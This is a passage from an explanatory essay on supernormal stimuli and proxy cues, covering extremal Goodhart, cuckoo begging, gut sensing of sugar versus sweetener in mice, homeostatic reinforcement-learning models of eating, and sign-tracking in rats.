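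An animal that followed such a rule could even be reasoning well about the objects it normally meets. Suppose that good items average 10 on some feature and bad items average 8, and that both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An item's *likelihood ratio* is how probable its value is among good items, divided by how probable that value is among bad ones. The natural logarithm of this ratio measures how strongly the value favours "good":

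log-likelihood ratio = (x − 8)²/2 − (x − 10)²/2 = 2(x − 9).

A value of 9 favours neither kind. A typical good item, at 10, has a log-likelihood ratio of 2, or odds of about 7 to 1 that it is good if both kinds are equally common. At 14 the ratio is 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. The ratio keeps rising with x, unlike the bell-shaped curves behind peak shift. By this measure, a value of 14 is far stronger evidence that an item is good than the value of any ordinary good item.

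But only about one good item in 30,000 would reach 14, so most animals would never meet one. The calculation at 14 depends on assumptions that experience with ordinary items hardly tests. It assumes an exact spread for the bad items. It also assumes that every item is good or bad in the ordinary way, which is no longer true once someone makes items that have the feature without the benefit. The table shows the chance that an item is good under different assumptions. In the last row, 1% of items are worthless imitations, with values spread evenly from 8 to 18, and the rest are half good and half bad.

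| Assumption | Item at 10 | Item at 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad items both have a standard deviation of 1 | 88% | 99.995% |
| Bad items have a standard deviation of 1.5 | 78% | 60% |
| As in the first row, but 1% of items are imitations | 88% | 6% |

The imitations make almost no difference to what an animal should conclude about an item with a cue value of 10, but they completely change what it should conclude at 14, because natural items almost never have that value and imitations often do. The formula is correct when there are no imitations, and it fails when they produce values that were once nearly impossible. Writers on Goodhart's law call a breakdown at extreme values *extremal Goodhart*.

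Researchers can produce a similar effect on purpose in a computer model of the brain. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used a model that predicts brain activity from video to search for the image that would most strongly activate a region that responds to faces. The best image produced about four times as much predicted activity as a portrait photograph. The search had found an input far outside the range of natural photographs that happened to score highly, and the paper cautions that the model was not treating it as a face in any everyday sense. No one showed the image to people in this comparison, so it doesn't establish that real brains would respond the same way.

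### Senders that exaggerate

If values of 14 arose only by chance, an animal could live its whole life and never meet one. They become common when another organism benefits from producing them. A cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves the hosts to feed its young. Cuckoo chicks have large, colourful mouths and beg intensely. Ross-Smith cites evidence that host parents find this more stimulating than their own chicks' begging, along with a study that disputes it. The call of a single cuckoo chick resembles that of a whole brood of reed warblers.

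Staddon's argument doesn't fully cover this case, because hosts have been meeting cuckoos for many generations and selection does act against feeding them, since hosts that do so raise fewer of their own young. But a host that became wary of loud, hungry chicks might starve its own, and cuckoos can evolve too. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, suggest that behaviour in such interactions is often outside the scope of game theory, which describes well-adapted behaviour at an evolutionary equilibrium. Receivers may never become well adapted if senders keep changing.

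Senders can also exploit preferences that existed before the signal did. Male least auklets, a kind of seabird, have no crest, but Ross-Smith cites an experiment in which females preferred males with artificial crests like those of related species. A male that happened to grow a crest would immediately have an advantage.

Not every sender gains by getting the largest possible response. Parent gulls would get more pecks if they had striped bills, but Ross-Smith argues that this could harm their chicks, which would use up energy on pecking and might be slow to turn from the bill to the food. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* reports a similar case, in which chicks pecked less at a plain red bill, like that of adults in the breeding season, than at one with a black tip, like that of adults in winter. A parent benefits when its chick eats, whereas a cuckoo benefits when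 the host keeps bringing food, so how far a sender exaggerates depends on what it gains from the response.

Product designers are senders of this kind, and they can work much faster than cuckoos because a company can try several versions of a product in a month and keep the one that sells best. The company can exploit an evolved response without intending to or knowing which one it is. It has some reason to provide the target along with the cue if satisfied customers come back, but less if sales depend only on the first response.

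### How far this carries over to people

Controlled experiments have found generalisation and peak shift in people, but under conditions that limit how far the results apply to everyday choices. A person can notice a rule such as "the larger one wins" and apply it to any new pair, however extreme. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* describes peak shift as emerging when people find it hard to use rules.

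The difference shows up in how people respond to extreme stimuli. *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*, a paper on how people's fear spreads from one stimulus to others, distinguishes people who judge a new stimulus by its similarity to a known one from those who follow a linear rule. As the stimulus becomes more extreme, a response based on similarity rises and then falls, as in the peak shift example, while one based on a linear rule tends to keep rising, like the log-likelihood ratio. So a strong response to an extreme stimulus might come from an automatic bias or from a rule the person has worked out. A rule-based response should be easier to change by telling the person that the rule no longer holds.

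These experiments mostly use simple stimuli whose meaning people learn in the laboratory. They make it plausible that exaggeration attracts people and other animals by the same mechanisms. They don't show that any particular product works this way, or that the response evolved.

Evidence about evolved human preferences is often less direct. Ross-Smith writes that people prefer exaggerated physical features, citing a 2006 study by Costa and Corazza that compared 776 artistic portraits with photographs of people of the same sex and similar age. The eyes and lips were larger and rounder in the portraits. This is good evidence that artists exaggerate these features, but weaker evidence that viewers prefer them exaggerated, because viewers may value a portrait for its composition, likeness or subject.

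### When "supernormal" explains something

Writers apply the term to people far more freely than these experiments justify. Barrett applies it to sugary drinks, stuffed animals, pornography and atomic bombs. *Machine Love* (2023), a paper on AI and human flourishing, adds cheesecake and social media. A critic can fairly object that the instinct each of these might exploit is easy to name and usually chosen afterwards. If we call cheesecake supernormal because it is popular, the term doesn't explain why it is popular. Cheesecake might sell well because it is cheap, familiar or filling.

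*Machine Love* avoids this problem in its simulations because the researchers set how attractive something is separately from how much good it does. Their simulated agents have a series of needs, including belonging. Some locations attract the agents more but satisfy that need more slowly, and the agents go to them anyway. For a real product, someone has to measure both quantities. High sales are at most evidence about attraction, and they also reflect price and advertising.

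Even with gulls, circular explanations are hard to avoid. One proposal is that chicks prefer red because their parents' bills are red. Ross-Smith replies that the bill's colour might equally have evolved to suit a preference chicks already had, and that there is no way to test which came first. An experimenter can, however, test the claim that chicks peck more at a striped rod than at a model head by counting pecks.

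A claim about people can be tested in the same way if it specifies the natural stimulus, the feature the product exaggerates and the response before anyone looks at how popular the product is. For Barrett's stuffed animals with huge eyes, the natural stimulus is presumably an infant's face, the feature is eye size relative to the face, and the response is an urge to look after it. Researchers could prepare pictures of infants that differ only in eye size, from smaller than any real infant's to much larger, and measure how long people look at each picture or how much effort they make to keep it on the screen. They would have to show every picture equally often, since the gull chicks in ten Cate's replication lost interest in the stimulus they saw most. They would also need equally strange pictures, such as infants with unusually large ears, to check whether people were only responding to novelty.

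If people responded most to eyes larger than any real infant's, and strange ears had no such effect, the toys' eyes would probably count as supernormal. Showing that the response evolved would take further evidence, such as tests of people who grew up without such toys and cartoons. If people responded most to eyes within the natural range, the toys' eyes would not be supernormal, even if the toys sold well.

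## Junk food and how taste is checked against nutrition

A gull chick that pecks at a painted rod never gets food from it, but a 30-second test gives the chick little chance to learn this. When an animal eats, by contrast, taste gives it a quick guess about what is in the food, and its body detects more over the following minutes and hours. If that later information changes what the animal chooses, its preference is not for the taste alone.

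This kind of learning would have increased fitness. In the modern environment of the earlier forager example, checking each sweet food before eating it averaged 0.8 units of fitness per food. Suppose instead that the forager meets each kind of food ten times, eats it once, and goes back only to the kinds that nourished it. The first meal averages −1, as it does for a forager that eats everything sweet, but each of the other nine encounters averages 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8, so the overall average is 1.52. But this works only if the forager can tell the kinds apart. If an empty drink looks, smells and tastes like a nourishing one, the forager will apply what it learns about one to the other.

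### Mice that cannot taste sweetness

De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, tested whether sugar attracts mice that cannot taste sweetness. The mice lacked TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to pass on sweet signals. Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious* describes the design. At first these mice did not prefer sugar water to plain water, while normal mice strongly did. After both groups had alternating access to water and sugar water for six days, the sweet-blind mice also drank more of the sugar water. When sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, replaced the sugar, normal mice drank more of it than of water, but sweet-blind mice did not.

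The sugar also caused the sweet-blind mice to release dopamine, a chemical that the brain uses in learning from rewards, but sucralose did not. Normal mice released dopamine in response to both, and no more for sugar than for sucralose. A similar dopamine response doesn't guarantee that the mice will go on choosing the two drinks equally, so Scientific American goes too far in concluding that calories add no reinforcing power to taste. The article more soundly cautions that all the mice had been short of food and water, which may have made calories matter more to them.

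Letting animals choose between sugar and sweetener gives clearer evidence. In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) gave mice one bottle of glucose and one of acesulfame K, a calorie-free sweetener, at about equally attractive concentrations. The nine mice at first drank from both bottles at similar rates, but by 48 hours they drank almost only glucose, even those that had initially preferred the sweetener. Mice that lacked the sweet taste receptor (five animals) or TRPM5 (seven animals) made the same switch, although they could not taste sweetness.

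What happens after swallowing can therefore make an animal prefer one of two tastes it had liked equally, and can create a preference even when the animal tastes no sweetness. Taste still mattered to the mice, however. Tan and colleagues also silenced the brainstem neurons that respond to sugar in the gut. Six mice treated this way still chose either sweet drink over water, but they never developed a preference for sugar over the sweetener. The attraction to sweetness and the later preference for sugar therefore depend on partly separate circuits. Beeler, McCutcheon and Cao (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found the same division in behaviour. Taste without nutrition still made animals prefer and consume a food, but it was much less effective than sugar at getting them to keep responding for more.

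### What the gut detects

Experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that these mice were not seeking energy, although de Araujo's paper attributes the sweet-blind animals' preference to calories. The experiments used MDG, a molecule similar enough to glucose for the gut to absorb it but which the body cannot use as fuel. Mice came to prefer MDG to the sweetener, just as they did glucose. They developed no such preference for fructose, which does supply energy.

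The explanation seems to be SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose from the gut into the cells of its lining. It also carries MDG, but not fructose. Nerve cells that responded to glucose in the gut also responded to MDG, and they largely stopped responding to glucose when the researchers blocked SGLT1. Table sugar is half glucose, so the sweet-blind mice in the 2008 experiment may have been responding to the glucose rather than to calories as such.

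MDG therefore triggers the gut's signal without supplying energy, just as saccharin triggers a sweet taste without supplying energy. The gut's signal is a better cue to energy than sweetness, because ordinary sweeteners don't produce it, but it is still a cue. When glucose in the gut always meant fuel, there was no selection pressure for a more exact signal. Fat has a similar effect. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, mice that at first preferred a sweetener to a fat emulsion drank almost nothing but the fat by 48 hours. They also came to prefer the fat to sugar with the same number of calories, so calories alone don't explain that preference either.

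In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) traced the signal to neuropod cells, which sit in the gut lining and connect directly to the vagus nerve, the main nerve between the gut and the brain. Of 26 cells that reacted to glucose (a sugar) or sucralose (a sweetener), 14 reacted only to glucose, 4 only to sucralose and 8 to both. The cells used glutamate to signal sugar and a different chemical messenger to signal sweetener. When the researchers interfered with the glutamate signal, mice lost their preference for sugar over sweetener.

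The two groups disagree about how much the gut responds to sweeteners. Fewer than 1% of the glucose-sensitive vagal neurons that Tan's group recorded responded to acesulfame K, whereas Buchanan's group saw the vagus nerve respond to three different sweeteners. Both results can be right, because Tan's group studied neurons selected for responding to glucose, while Buchanan's group measured the activity of the whole nerve. It is less clear which route the signal takes. *Learning of food preferences*, a review, cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons had cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm. The vagus may be the fast route, and a slower one, perhaps through the blood, may also carry the information.

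*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports on mice that could not taste sweetness and had received sugar on one side of a cage and sucralose on the other. Two comparison groups later chose the sugar side 70% and 79% of the time. Mice without these neurons, which are in a brain region that helps regulate hunger, chose it 50% of the time, which is chance. The same group had earlier found that mice prefer sucralose, which provides no energy, to sugar if and only if sucralose comes with artificial stimulation of their dopamine neurons. The stimulation supplied the signal that energy normally causes.

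Mice want the nutrient to some extent, in the sense that their preference responds to what the food does in the body. But the MDG result is evidence against their wanting it in the sense that the preference would last only if the food nourished them. The experiments also don't show whether a mouse enjoys the sugar more or is only more drawn to it.

### Reward as a reduction in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a mathematical model of how taste and bodily need might combine. The body has an ideal state, or *setpoint*, for each thing it regulates, such as glucose or temperature. *Drive* is the distance between the body's current state H and its setpoint H*. For a single variable,

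D(H) = |H* − H|^(n/m),

where n and m control how steeply drive grows with distance. If food changes the state by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

An animal can't wait hours to find out K, so the model has it use an estimate K̂ based on taste and smell. The reward it experiences while eating is

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂).

If the setpoint is 100, the current state is 90, and drive is the distance between them (n/m = 1), drive starts at 10. Suppose a food's taste signals 8 units, but the food delivers only 2. Based on the taste, drive should fall to 2, so the animal gets a reward of 8. But the state rises only to 92, and drive falls only to 8. The animal learns to seek this food as if it were four times as useful as it is. A plainer food that signals 5 units and delivers 5 would relieve its hunger much more but give less reward.

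With squared distance (n/m = 2), the reward is 100 − 4 = 96 and the true reduction is 100 − 64 = 36, so the food seems about 2.7 times as good as it is. Keramati and Gutkin prefer such a curved drive function because it makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal. At a state of 80, the same taste would bring a reward of 400 − 144 = 256, while with plain distance it would still bring 8.

When the estimate is accurate, seeking reward keeps the body healthy. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight an animal gives to each moment compared with the one before. Since each reward is a drop in drive, most of the terms in the discounted total cancel:

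r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

Because the starting drive D₀ is fixed, maximizing total reward also minimizes total deviation from the setpoint. This holds only if each reward is a real drop in drive. If an animal systematically overestimates from taste how much a food will reduce its drive, it can collect a lot of reward while its body stays far from the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin as such an overestimate.

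But an overestimate does not by itself lead to overeating. Suppose the animal in the first example, with plain distance, goes on eating as long as the next portion promises a positive reward:

| Portion | State before eating | Reward promised by taste | Real reduction in drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 92 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 94 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 96 | 0 | 2 |

The animal stops at 96, short of the setpoint of 100, because it estimates from the taste that another portion would take it to 104. An animal with an accurate estimate would have eaten five portions and reached 100. The misleading taste makes this food too attractive to a hungry animal and then makes the animal stop too soon. With saccharin, which provides no energy, the state would stay at 90 and the animal would keep expecting each sip to add 8, so it would drink too much.

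### When the taste estimate gets corrected

Several experiments fit the idea that sensations in the mouth provide the reward, while what reaches the body determines fullness. In a 1969 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water and were then offered a new key. They pecked the new key eagerly until they had drunk enough if it delivered water to the mouth, but never came to peck it readily if the water went straight to the stomach. When the water arrived partly by each route, the animals still stopped after the same total amount.

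Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, model an experiment on mice that were short of sodium. Pumping salt water into their stomachs beforehand did not reduce how much salt water they drank in a ten-minute test. A constant salty taste during the test did reduce it, even though the taste brought little or no relief from the shortage.

A body that never corrected its estimates would be easy to fool for life. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, therefore add a learning rule to the model. After each taste, the estimate moves some fraction ε of the way towards what the food delivered:

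new K̂ = old K̂ + ε(K − old K̂).

If ε is 0.25, the estimate of 8 in the example falls to 6.5 after one portion and to about 2.3 after ten. Under this rule, empty food should lose its attraction with experience. It attracts at first because the model gives the estimate an innate starting value. This fits the finding that rats' dopamine neurons respond the first time the rats taste salt solution.

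Salt-deprived rats will drink lithium chloride as readily as table salt, apparently because the same taste fibres respond to both. The rats simulated by Duriez and colleagues also chose each salt about 40% of the time and avoided potassium. This supports the model less than it seems to, because the team gave sodium and lithium the same starting estimate and adjusted the model until it matched real rats' low preference for potassium.

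Mice come to prefer MDG, which is hard to explain with the learning rule. MDG provides no energy, so K is zero, and under the rule mice should lose interest in it, as they do in sweetener. The rule would work better if the correction came from the gut's estimate of K instead of K itself. Taste provides a first estimate and the gut a more accurate one, but at neither stage does the animal compare the food with the energy it finally provides. Slower signals, such as changes in stored fat, may add a further check.

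A simulated animal can do without these estimates. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot in a simulator to find red and blue food. They rewarded it for keeping two internal nutrients near their setpoints, with small penalties for effort and bad posture. A sweetener that supplied neither nutrient would not have raised the robot's reward, because the reward depended on the nutrients themselves. This was possible because each piece of food changed the robot's internal state at once, whereas a mouse has to digest its food first.

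### Very palatable food

Since overestimation makes an animal stop too soon, the model needs something else to explain why animals go on eating rich food when they are full. Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T, which is zero for ordinary food and positive for food loaded with fat, sugar or salt:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T.

The bonus doesn't depend on need. The reasons for adding it come partly from drug experiments. Stimulating opioid receptors in one of the brain's reward areas makes animals eat more high-fat food in particular, and people who take a drug that blocks opioid receptors rate palatable food as less pleasant.

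With squared distance, adding T has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/2K. If each portion delivers 2 units (K = 2) and T is 20, the effective setpoint rises from 100 to 105. An animal at 100 gets a reward of 0 − 4 + 20 = 16 for another portion, then 8 for the next. At 104 the reward is zero and it stops, whereas with ordinary food of the same content it would have stopped at 100. If each portion delivered 10 units, the same bonus would raise the effective setpoint by only 1, so the model predicts more overeating when a palatable food provides little nutrition per portion. This result depends on the shape of the drive function. With plain distance, each portion beyond the setpoint would reduce the reward by 2 but add a bonus of 20, so the animal would never stop.

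The same equation can also describe an animal that underestimates its own state by T/2K and so acts hungrier than it is. A bonus for pleasure, a higher setpoint and misjudged hunger all predict the same amount of eating when there is only one food, but they suggest different things about what the animal wants. An animal that misjudges its hunger is trying to reach the right state and failing. One that eats for the bonus also has another aim, and correcting its estimate of the food's nutrients would not change how much it eats.

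Keramati and Gutkin gave simulated animals two foods with equal nutritional content, one more palatable than the other. The animals preferred the palatable food and settled above the setpoint. The simulation shows that a reward bonus for palatability is enough to produce overeating, but Keramati and Gutkin added the bonus for that purpose.

*Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain* provides evidence from real mice. Normal mice on a high-fat diet ate 16 kilocalories a day. When the researchers added a ball of chocolate food rich in fat and sugar, the mice ate 18, half of it from the chocolate. Mice without TRPM5 ate 13 kilocalories a day with or without the chocolate, and when they had it, only 3 came from it. So only mice with normal taste ate extra, as expected if the bonus depends on taste. But the mice without TRPM5 already ate less before they got chocolate, and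 TRPM5 is involved in tasting bitter and savoury food as well as sweet, so the difference may not be due to sweetness alone.

Overeating can also happen because an animal is pursuing a nutrient. An animal that needs several nutrients but has only one unbalanced food must eat too much of one nutrient or too little of another, and Yoshida and colleagues describe how different species make different compromises. Suppose an animal needs 20 units of protein a day. It can get them from 100 units of a food that is one-fifth protein, but it has to eat 200 units of a food that is one-tenth protein. On the second food, the animal is overeating as measured by total energy, even though it stops when it reaches its protein target. To distinguish this from overeating driven by a cue, an experimenter would have to vary the taste while keeping the protein the same.

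### From mice to people

Most of this evidence comes from rodents. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, a review, accepts that sweetness and calories can reinforce behaviour separately in animals, but cautions that the rodent experiments do not show that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat. Buchanan and colleagues grew miniature pieces of human gut lining from one donor and found that table sugar made the tissue release glutamate but sucralose did not, as in mice. This suggests that human guts can make the same distinction, but the experiment did not test how much it matters to a person who also sees the price, reads the label and remembers earlier meals.

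The obvious experiment for people is to let them eat freely from a diet of ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives, and then from a plainer diet. If they eat more of the first, it may be because its taste gives them a bonus like T. But such diets usually differ in other ways too, and each difference could produce the result without any special pull of taste:

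- **Energy density.** People may stop at a certain weight or volume of food. Someone who always eats 600 grams at dinner gets 720 kilocalories from food with 1.2 per gram and 1,080 from food with 1.8.
- **Eating speed.** Signals of fullness take time. If they start after 15 minutes, a person who eats soft food at 50 kilocalories a minute will have eaten 750 by then, and one who chews through tougher food at 30 a minute will have eaten 450.
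- **Duration.** People may still be learning what the new food does. If the estimate in the earlier example moved only 2% of the way towards the truth at each meal, it would still be about 4.6 after two weeks of three meals a day, when the true value was 2.

Researchers can deal with the first two by matching the diets for density and texture, and with the last by running a longer trial. They would also need to match the diets for protein. Even a well-matched trial would show only that people ate more of one diet, not whether they expected more nourishment from it or simply liked it better. To find that out, researchers would have to ask them or test their expectations separately.

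### Diet drinks and appetite drugs

Someone who buys a diet drink has usually read the label, so the purchase is better evidence about what they want than a mouse's first sip of sweetener. The model shows why. Put the buyer slightly above the setpoint, at 102, with squared distance. Let a sugared drink deliver 8 units, let the diet drink deliver none, and give both a taste bonus of 20. If the buyer believes the label, the rewards are:

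| | Water | Diet drink | Sugared drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 102, slightly overfed | 0 | 20 | 4 − 100 + 20 = −76 |
| At 90, hungry | 0 | 20 | 100 − 4 + 20 = 116 |

An overfed buyer should choose the diet drink and a hungry buyer the sugared one. If people valued drinks only for their energy, the diet drink would be worth no more to them than water. So someone who knows that a drink contains no energy and still prefers it to water wants something else from it, which might be the sweetness, the pleasure of it, the fizz or the caffeine. A fair test of the sweetness would compare the drink with an unsweetened one that has the same fizz and caffeine. If the same person refuses the sugared version, that shows they care about energy too, but want less of it.

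This also explains why such a buyer doesn't behave like Tan's mice, which abandoned the sweetener when they had both drinks available. A mouse can learn which drink has a better effect on its gut, but it can't choose the other one in order to lose weight. The buyer's gut may be sending the same signal in favour of sugar while the buyer acts on other reasons. If so, diet-drink buyers who didn't know which drink was which should choose the sugared one more often over several days. If they didn't, that would suggest that the gut's signal influences people's choices less than it influences mice's.

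GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, separate appetite from need in a different way. They imitate a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and people who take them usually feel less hungry. In the model, such a drug could make the body seem fuller than it is, or it could shrink the bonus for palatable food. For a person at 90 who is offered a portion that delivers 2 units, with squared distance and a bonus of 20 for the palatable version, the rewards would be:

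| | Plain food | Very palatable food |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 36 | 56 |
| Drug makes the body seem 10 units fuller | −4 | 16 |
| Drug removes the bonus | 36 | 36 |

In the second row, a person would turn down dinner and still be tempted by dessert. In the third, they would enjoy dinner as before but not find dessert especially appealing. A drug that did both would make them indifferent or averse to all food. Users would eat less in all three cases, so asking whether they eat less can't distinguish between them. It would be more useful to ask which foods they have stopped thinking about and whether they still enjoy those foods when they eat them.

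Whichever way the drug works, people who take it to lose weight have chosen to weaken their own attraction to food. That would be an odd choice for someone who wanted only the taste or the pleasure of eating. They aren't after energy either, because most already have more than they need. They want to be thinner or healthier, and sweetness didn't signal either of those to their ancestors.

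## Slot machines and how a cue comes to be wanted for itself

Newborns already like sweetness, but the lights and sounds of a slot machine become attractive only through experience, by coming before a payout or along with it. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) describes casinos as full of such cues and argues that these cues can become excessively attractive over time.

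A player may respond to the jingle only because it leads her to expect money. If so, she should lose interest in it once she stops caring about the money. The jingle may instead have become attractive in its own right, in which case she would keep responding to it. While she still wants the money, her behavior looks the same either way. Most of the experiments that try to separate the two explanations use rats.

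### Wanting, liking and dopamine

*Wanting* is being motivated to get something, and *liking* is getting pleasure from it. They usually go together, but researchers can separate them by interfering with dopamine. Heck and colleagues describe mice with a genetic defect that prevents them from making dopamine. These mice can climb the walls of their cages, but they don't approach food and would starve surrounded by it. When researchers help them to eat, they take normal amounts and prefer sugar to blander food. They seem to like sugar without wanting it enough to go and get it. The separation isn't perfect, because preferring one food to another is itself a mild kind of wanting.

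There are two main accounts of what dopamine does, and on either of them it is at most a proxy for how good a reward is. On the first, it signals a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019), in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*, use the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

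δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward the animal has just received, V(now) is what it expected a moment ago, V(next) is what it expects from here on, and γ is a discount for delay. A positive error raises the animal's estimate for next time, and a negative one lowers it. Suppose food is worth 1 and there is no discount. Unexpected food then produces an error of 1. Once the animal has learned that a light always comes before the food, the light produces the error of 1 because it arrives without warning. The food then produces no error. In many experiments, dopamine bursts shift from the food to the light in the same way.

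On the second account, dopamine gives a cue *incentive salience*, which makes the animal notice the cue, approach it and work for it. This makes the cue attractive immediately, whereas the prediction error on the first account corrects what the animal will expect in future.

In one experiment, rats learned that a cue came before a squirt of brine about three times as salty as seawater, which they find disgusting. When their bodies became short of sodium, the cue attracted them at once, before they had tasted the brine in their new state. If they had relied on a stored estimate of the cue's value, they should have stayed away until a few more squirts corrected the estimate. Heck and colleagues count such results as evidence for incentive salience. The experiment also shows that a learned cue's attraction can depend on what the body needs, so a cue that has become attractive may still be connected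 to the target.

### Approaching the signal or the food

In the 1930s, the researcher Zener rang a bell before feeding dogs that were free to move. Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012) recount in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* that some dogs took a few steps towards the bell, others glanced at it and then stared at the food pan, and others looked back and forth. Approaching the signal is called *sign-tracking*, and approaching the place where the reward arrives is called *goal-tracking*.

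Laboratories now usually study this in rats. A lever slides into the cage for about eight seconds, and then food drops into a cup nearby. The food comes whatever the rat does, but some rats still press, sniff and gnaw the lever. Meyer and colleagues pooled the results of 1,878 rats and scored each from −1 (cup) to +1 (lever) according to which it went to more often, on more trials and more quickly. They classed rats at +0.5 or above as sign-trackers and those at −0.5 or below as goal-trackers, but called these cutoffs somewhat arbitrary. By the fifth day, rats that touched the lever more tended to visit the cup less.

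Meyer and colleagues list three marks of a cue with incentive salience: animals approach it, they will work to get it, and it spurs them to seek the reward. The lever has all three effects more strongly in sign-trackers. They will learn a new response just to make the lever appear, which is about as close as a rat comes to wanting a cue for its own sake.

Sign-trackers and goal-trackers also have different dopamine responses, although they learn equally well that the lever predicts food. The dopamine burst moves from the food to the lever in sign-trackers but stays with the food in goal-trackers. Heck and colleagues argue that if dopamine only signalled prediction errors, the burst should move in both. But *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking* describes a model that uses prediction errors and still reproduces the difference, by giving each animal one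 prediction tied to the sign and another tied to the goal. The dopamine pattern therefore rules out only the simplest version of the prediction-error account. Heck and colleagues also describe hybrid theories, in which prediction errors give a cue its salience.

Recent work has looked to dopamine receptors for the source of the difference. Amissah, Tripi and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach*, gave 48 male rats a drug that activates one type of receptor, D2, and split them into two halves by how much it made them move. The more sensitive half later touched the lever more but visited the food cup about as often as the others. This result is a correlation, reported in a preprint. The two halves also differed in how much they moved after an injection of plain salt water, so how active the rats were in general may explain some of it.

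### Making the sugar repellent

Researchers use *outcome devaluation*, one of several tests of what a desire is for, to find out whether a rat that gnaws the lever still wants the food. They make the food unattractive and then check whether the rat gnaws the lever less.

Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, did this with 48 male rats. In each training session, a lever came out 25 times. Each time, it stayed out for 8 seconds while a light flashed, and then a drop of sugar water arrived in a receptacle. After 7 or 15 sessions, the researchers divided the rats into two groups that behaved similarly. One group drank sugar water in their home cages and was immediately injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other group got the same injection without the sugar water, then drank sugar water a day later,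 before a harmless injection. Both groups therefore had similar experience of sugar and of illness, but only the first had reason to connect them.

The rats then went back to the test cage. The lever came out as before, but no sugar followed. This matters because a rat that tasted the sugar again could have learned directly that the lever now led to something nasty. Without the taste, a rat could respond to the devaluation only by putting together two things it knew, that the lever meant sugar and that sugar had made it ill. Afterwards the researchers offered sugar in the home cage, and many rats in the first group drank none. Behaviour in the test cage had changed as follows:

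| Rats | Lever presses | Visits to the receptacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar paired with illness (24) | Rose | Fell, but perhaps by chance |
| Goal-tracking half of that group (12) | Rose | Fell, but perhaps by chance |
| Sign-tracking half of that group (12) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Sugar not paired with illness (24) | No clear change | No clear change |

The result is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The drop in visits to the receptacle was not statistically significant by the usual standard, but a separate analysis supports it. The more strongly a rat had tracked the goal in training, the more its visits fell after the illness, and the control group showed no such relationship. There is better evidence that the lever still attracted the rats, since presses went up. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the rats may have pressed more because they had lost interest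 in the receptacle. *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* reports that devaluation reduced goal-tracking but not sign-tracking in adult rats.

Few of Morrison's rats were strong sign-trackers. She and her colleagues split the group at its median score, which was −0.47, so the "sign-tracking half" included many rats that preferred the receptacle. Those rats kept visiting it after the illness. Morrison and colleagues propose that the receptacle had itself become attractive to them, much like the lever. If so, an observer can't tell what a rat wants just from where it goes.

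### A model with two ways of valuing

The model that Cinotti and colleagues use can account for this pattern. It combines two systems. One learns what leads to what, and plans. The other stores a value for each object, such as the lever or the food site, and updates that value only through experience with the object. For each action the model computes

P = (1 − ω)A + ωV,

where A is the planner's score for the action compared with the best one available, V is the stored value of the object, and ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight on stored value. The higher P is, the more often the animal chooses the action.

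Take some invented values. The planner scores going to the food site at 0, because that is the best action, and going to the lever at −0.3, because it is a detour. The stored values are 0.6 for the lever and 0.4 for the food site. The food site has the lower value because the rat also visits it between trials and finds it empty, whereas the lever is there only when food is coming. Now let the sugar become worthless. The planner no longer cares where the rat goes, so both of its scores become 0. The stored values stay as they were, since the rat has had no new experience of the lever or the food site. With the degree of randomness that Cinotti and colleagues assume, a rat choosing between these two actions would go to the lever this often:

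| | Before illness | After illness |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly a planner (ω = 0.2) | 21% | 57% |
| Mostly guided by stored value (ω = 0.8) | 66% | 74% |

The planner changes most, moving towards the lever as Morrison's goal-trackers did. This happens because the plan to get sugar no longer outweighs the lever's stored pull, which has not grown.

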